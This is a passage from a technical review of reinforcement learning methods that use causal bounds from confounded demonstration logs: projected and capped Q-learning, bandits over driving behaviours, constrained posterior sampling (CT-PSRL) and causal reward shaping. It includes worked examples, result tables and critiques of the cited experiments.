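If the interval contains the true value, projection moves any estimate outside the interval closer to that value and leaves other estimates unchanged. Suppose the interval runs from 1.0 to 3.1, the true value is 2.6, and a lucky trial raises the estimate to 9. Projection lowers the estimate to 3.1, which reduces the error from 6.4 to 0.5. Q-learning with projection therefore still converges to the true value if the learner keeps trying every action and reduces the learning rate appropriately.

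Projection is also safe when the true value lies at an endpoint of the interval. It then cuts off random errors on one side, which biases the estimate for a while, but the errors vanish as the learning rate falls. For UCB-Q learning, a valid cap is never below the true value, so the capped estimate stays optimistic, as the algorithm requires.

These arguments require a new context at each step. But Zhang and Zavlanos's algorithms, as printed, draw one context per episode, so ordinary Q-learning may not converge to the value in their averaged model.

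Invalid bounds can cause a permanent error. If the demonstrator reaches [0,2] only when u = 0, the log gives an interval of 0.49 to 0.79 for the success of "up", and the red plan's value appears to lie between 5.0 and 7.1. If the context lasts the whole episode, the red plan's true value is −3.5 and the green plan's is 2.4. A learner that projects its estimate onto these bounds can never value the red plan below 5.0, so it keeps choosing red however often it fails.

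The learner could detect this error by also keeping an unprojected average of its results. A cap that is too low is harder to detect because it stops the learner from collecting evidence that the cap is wrong. If the left slot machine's cap were 0.30, the learner would play it once and then almost always choose the right machine, which pays 0.36. It would lose about 0.30 per play, as the naive learner does.

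### How much the log contributed on the grid

Zhang and Zavlanos tested both algorithms on the two grid problems, one with context-dependent rewards and one with context-dependent movement. They compared each algorithm with its ordinary version by plotting the estimated value of the starting cell [2,0], averaged over 10 runs. In both problems, the bounded learners approached the true value with much less experience. Zhang and Zavlanos attribute the gain in Q-learning to smaller early errors, and the gain in UCB-Q learning to fewer visits to low-value states.

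The test is very small, with 25 cells, two contexts and at most four uncertain state-action pairs. The results appear only as plots, and the bounds come from exact probabilities instead of a finite log. More seriously, the bounds include knowledge of the rest of the grid, which the ordinary learners start without.

We can separate the two sources of information in the movement problem by calculating the caps from the map alone, which allows "up" to succeed every time.

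| Plan | Cap from the map alone | Cap from the map and the log | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try "up" from [0,2], then enter red | 8.0 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Try "up" from [4,2], then enter green | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The log lowers each cap by only 0.4. The cap for red remains far above the true value of green, so the learner still has to find out for itself that "up" usually fails at [0,2]. Most of the advantage of capped UCB-Q learning in this problem probably comes from the map.

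The log contributes more to the lower bounds, which only the projected algorithm uses, and to the reward problem. In the reward problem, the cap on entering red from [0,3] drops from 10 to 3.84 with the log, but the cap on entering red from [1,4] is still 8.59. A third learner with the map but no log would have shown how much the demonstrations helped.

### Choosing between driving behaviours

Liu and colleagues use the bandit approach for their simulated racing car. The slot machines are two policies that imitate the expert's driving behaviours. In each episode the learner picks one, drives with it, and improves it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward is 1 for finishing, −0.08 for each step in which the car hits the track boundary, and −0.003 for any other step. An episode ends at the finish line or after 500 steps.

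Behaviour 0 (straight-track driving) has the higher average return in the log, but behaviour 1 (curved-track driving) does better on the real mixture of tracks, where it returns 0.22 and behaviour 0 returns −0.10.

The algorithm gives behaviour k the index

V_k + √(2f / T_k),

where V_k is its average return so far, T_k is the number of times the learner has chosen it and f controls exploration. It lowers the index to the causal upper bound if necessary and picks the behaviour with the highest result. Liu and colleagues compared this with the same algorithm without bounds and with a single policy that imitates all the expert's drives. Over 10 runs each, the version with bounds learned fastest and varied least.

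The bounds do not explain this result. They rest on the assumption that the expert chose well, so both behaviours have the same upper bound, the expert's average return of 0.407. The algorithm is supposed to discard any behaviour whose upper bound is below another's lower bound. The lower bounds are −0.89 and −2.69, so it discards nothing. It can never discard anything using bounds of this kind, because the expert's average return is never below a natural lower bound.

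A common cap also doesn't help the learner choose between the two behaviours. If both indices exceed 0.407, the cap makes them equal. If only one does, the learner picks that behaviour with or without the cap. If neither does, the cap has no effect.

The cap may not change how often the learner tries each behaviour. Suppose f is constant, the learner uses ordinary averages, and the behaviours do not improve. Both versions of the algorithm then try each behaviour until its index falls below 0.407, and make identical choices afterwards. With f = 1 and average returns equal to the true ones, this takes about 8 trials of behaviour 0 and 57 of behaviour 1, and the cap changes only the order of these trials.

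Order could matter in the real experiment because the learner trains whichever behaviour it chooses. If the program broke ties in favour of behaviour 1, that behaviour would get more training early on. Liu and colleagues do not state how they break ties or which f they use. Swapping the labels of the two behaviours and repeating the experiment would test this explanation.

Another possible cause is the way the algorithm updates its averages. As printed, it gives a new return a weight of 1/(i + 1) in episode i, regardless of how often the learner has tried that behaviour. If the second trial of a behaviour came in episode 100, it would have a weight of about 1%, so a lucky or unlucky first trial could influence choices for a long time. The difference between the two bandit algorithms could also be partly chance, because each was run only 10 times.

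Even without bounds, the bandit has an advantage over the single imitator because it can start from a policy that imitates one coherent behaviour instead of a mixture of two.

### Sampling only models that fit the bounds

*Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* (Azizi, Boeken and colleagues, 2024) extends capped Thompson sampling to sequences of actions, assuming one-step contexts. It builds on posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, in which the learner begins with a prior distribution over possible rewards and transition probabilities. In each episode, the learner draws one complete model from this distribution, follows the best policy for that model, and updates the distribution with what it observes.

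Their version, CT-PSRL, sets the prior probability of every model outside the natural bounds to zero. In practice, it redraws until the sampled model satisfies the bounds. For "up" from [0,2], which has two outcomes and a propensity of 0.22, this removes 22% of a uniform prior. With four possible next cells, it would remove 53%. If the propensity were also 0.9, only one uniform draw in a thousand would satisfy the bounds, so redrawing could be slow at first.

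Azizi and colleagues also show that a second demonstrator can narrow the intervals. When both demonstrators face the same distribution of contexts, the learner can intersect their intervals, as it does with an instrument. With one demonstrator and two actions, the widths of the two intervals always add up to 1, and each can be at most 1. They construct two demonstrators that almost always take different actions, which makes both combined intervals as narrow as desired. Each demonstrator's data are then close to what an experiment on the action it usually takes would give. With more actions, the learner needs more such demonstrators.

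The demonstrators can also complement each other by using the context differently. The table adds a second demonstrator to the running example. This demonstrator's own interval for "up" is 0.10 to 0.88.

| Second demonstrator's chance of trying "up" | Its own interval | Combined interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 if u = 0, 0.13 if u = 1 | 0.09 to 0.86 | 0.10 to 0.86 |
| 0.1 if u = 0, 0.7 if u = 1 | 0.04 to 0.46 | 0.10 to 0.46 |

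Adding data from a second skilled demonstrator barely narrows the bounds, but adding data from one that reads the context backwards halves their width. That demonstrator's frequent failures show that "up" often does not work. This cannot be learned from the first demonstrator's log, because the first demonstrator avoids "up" when it is likely to fail.

Azizi and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on three small problems: a chain of three positions in which the context can reverse the effects of the two actions, a problem with three states, and a grid. For each problem, they compared ordinary posterior sampling with CT-PSRL using one log, logs from two near-optimal demonstrators, or logs from one near-optimal and one much worse demonstrator. The logs for the first two problems contained 50,000 transitions each.

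Across five random seeds, using one log reduced cumulative regret, mostly in the first few episodes. Adding a second log reduced it considerably further, and the worse demonstrator's log was the more useful addition. On the chain, the combined bounds were narrow enough to identify the best policy before the learner took any action.

The method assumes exact bounds. Here too, an invalid bound does permanent harm, because it gives the true model zero prior probability and no later evidence can change that. Azizi and colleagues suggest adapting the method to estimated bounds in future work. Their regret guarantee covers only uninformative bounds, where CT-PSRL is the same as the ordinary method, so only the experiments support the claim that the bounds help.

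### Rewarding progress towards promising states

Reward shaping uses the bounds in a way that tolerates errors. It adds a small reward for moving towards promising states, so the learner receives guidance before it reaches a distant goal. In potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, each state has a potential φ(s), and the learner trains on

r + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Over a whole run, the potentials of all later states cancel. The discounted total changes by −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and is the same for every policy. Even large errors in the potentials therefore leave the best policy unchanged, though they can slow learning.

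Ng and colleagues noted that the optimal value of each state is a good potential for reward shaping. Li and colleagues show that estimating these values from confounded data can produce a misleading potential. In the earlier example of the walking robot, regaining balance should raise the potential by 0.5. The naive values from the competent demonstrator's log leave it unchanged, and those from the incompetent demonstrator's log lower it by 19, so a learner that used the second log would receive a large penalty for regaining its balance.

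Li and colleagues instead set the potential to V_high, the upper bound from the causal Bellman equation. With several logs, they use the lowest upper bound available for each state. (Their formula for a fixed number of steps gives both potentials the same time index. If the potentials change over time, they cancel only when φ(s′) has the index of the next step.)

Optimistic potentials encourage exploration. Q-learning on shaped rewards with all estimates starting at zero is equivalent to Q-learning on the original rewards with the estimate for every action in state s starting at φ(s). When φ is V_high, the learner begins with high estimates for states that might be valuable and lowers them if the results are worse than estimated. The potential is the same for every action in a state, so it helps the learner choose between states but does not directly rank actions.

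The guidance from shaping can be weak. In the earlier two-state example, the upper bounds are 8.6 for the good state and 7.5 for the poor one. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds 0.24 to the reward for moving from the poor state to the good one and subtracts 0.75 for staying in the poor state. This favours the good state, but the potentials differ by only 1.1, while the naive values differ by 6.

Li and colleagues add the shaping to a UCB learner and prove that this can give a smaller regret bound than without shaping. The bound depends on the gaps in value between the best action and the others. They describe their result as the first of its kind for potential-based shaping in a learner that explores without building a model. Their simulations agree with the theory.

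### Shaping with missing sensors

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, apply the method to simulated robots with continuous states and actions. The demonstrators had all the sensors, while the learner lacked one or more. Since any exact continuous action has zero propensity, they replace parts of the causal Bellman equation with approximations:

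- A Gaussian probability density replaces the propensity.
- An average over the demonstrator's actions replaces the maximum over all actions.
- The best state that a neural network predicts the robot could reach nearby replaces the best state anywhere.
- The highest recorded reward replaces the highest possible reward.

The last three changes can make the result too low, and a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, so the learned potential is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. This would be a serious problem for a cap, but shaping does not require a guaranteed bound.

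The researchers removed sensors in 18 different ways across six tasks. The learner used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, for one million steps in the walking and running tasks and three million in the two tasks with a robotic hand. They compared causal shaping with four alternatives:

- SAC without shaping.
- SAC with potentials from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates values from logs but does not account for confounding.
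- SAC with potentials from T-REX, which infers a reward function from demonstrations.
- SAC with a memory of earlier observations.

The table gives the best average return that each method reached in six of the settings.

| Robot and missing information | No shaping | CQL | T-REX | Memory | Causal shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 1,344 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, angular motion of torso and joints | 372 | 422 | 367 | 3,468 | 1,442 |
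| HalfCheetah, angle of front tip | 2,013 | 2,039 | 2,059 | 7,957 | 2,055 |
| Walker2D, forward velocity | 3,640 | 3,766 | 2,830 | 1,105 | 4,295 |
| Ant, angular velocity of torso | 3,750 | 3,190 | 3,662 | 1,225 | 2,963 |
| Robotic hand opening a door, arm angle | 1,472 | 415 | 1,659 | −27 | 1,725 |

Causal shaping scored higher than unshaped SAC in 15 of the 18 settings and had the highest score of all five methods in eight. Its score averaged 1.29 times the unshaped score across settings, with a median of 1.09 times. Without the second Hopper setting in the table, the average falls to 1.14. Scores also varied widely between runs, and in the door task the standard deviations were nearly as large as the averages.

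Some of the gains were in learning speed. Without its forward velocity, the Hopper passed a return of 3,000 after about 400,000 steps with causal shaping and almost 900,000 without shaping, although both versions finished with similar scores.

Memory averaged 1.93, higher than causal shaping, but its median was only 0.89. It worked very well in some Hopper and HalfCheetah settings and failed in most others. Its successes suggest that the learner could infer some missing readings from earlier observations. Joint angles change gradually from one step to the next, and this persistence does not fit the one-step model.

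The experiments also depart from the theory of shaping. The learner's discount factor is 0.99, but the shaping term uses a discount factor of 1, so the potentials do not cancel exactly. At each step, the learner receives an extra reward equal to 1% of the scaled potential, which favors states with high potential and can in principle change which policy is best.

Juliani and colleagues multiply the shaping term by a factor chosen separately for each task. They tried 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and kept the value that performed best. They note that performance is sensitive to this factor and suggest tuning it automatically in future work. Testing each value requires its own training runs in the environment, and the reported step counts do not include them. A learner that had to find the factor itself could use up the trials that shaping saved.
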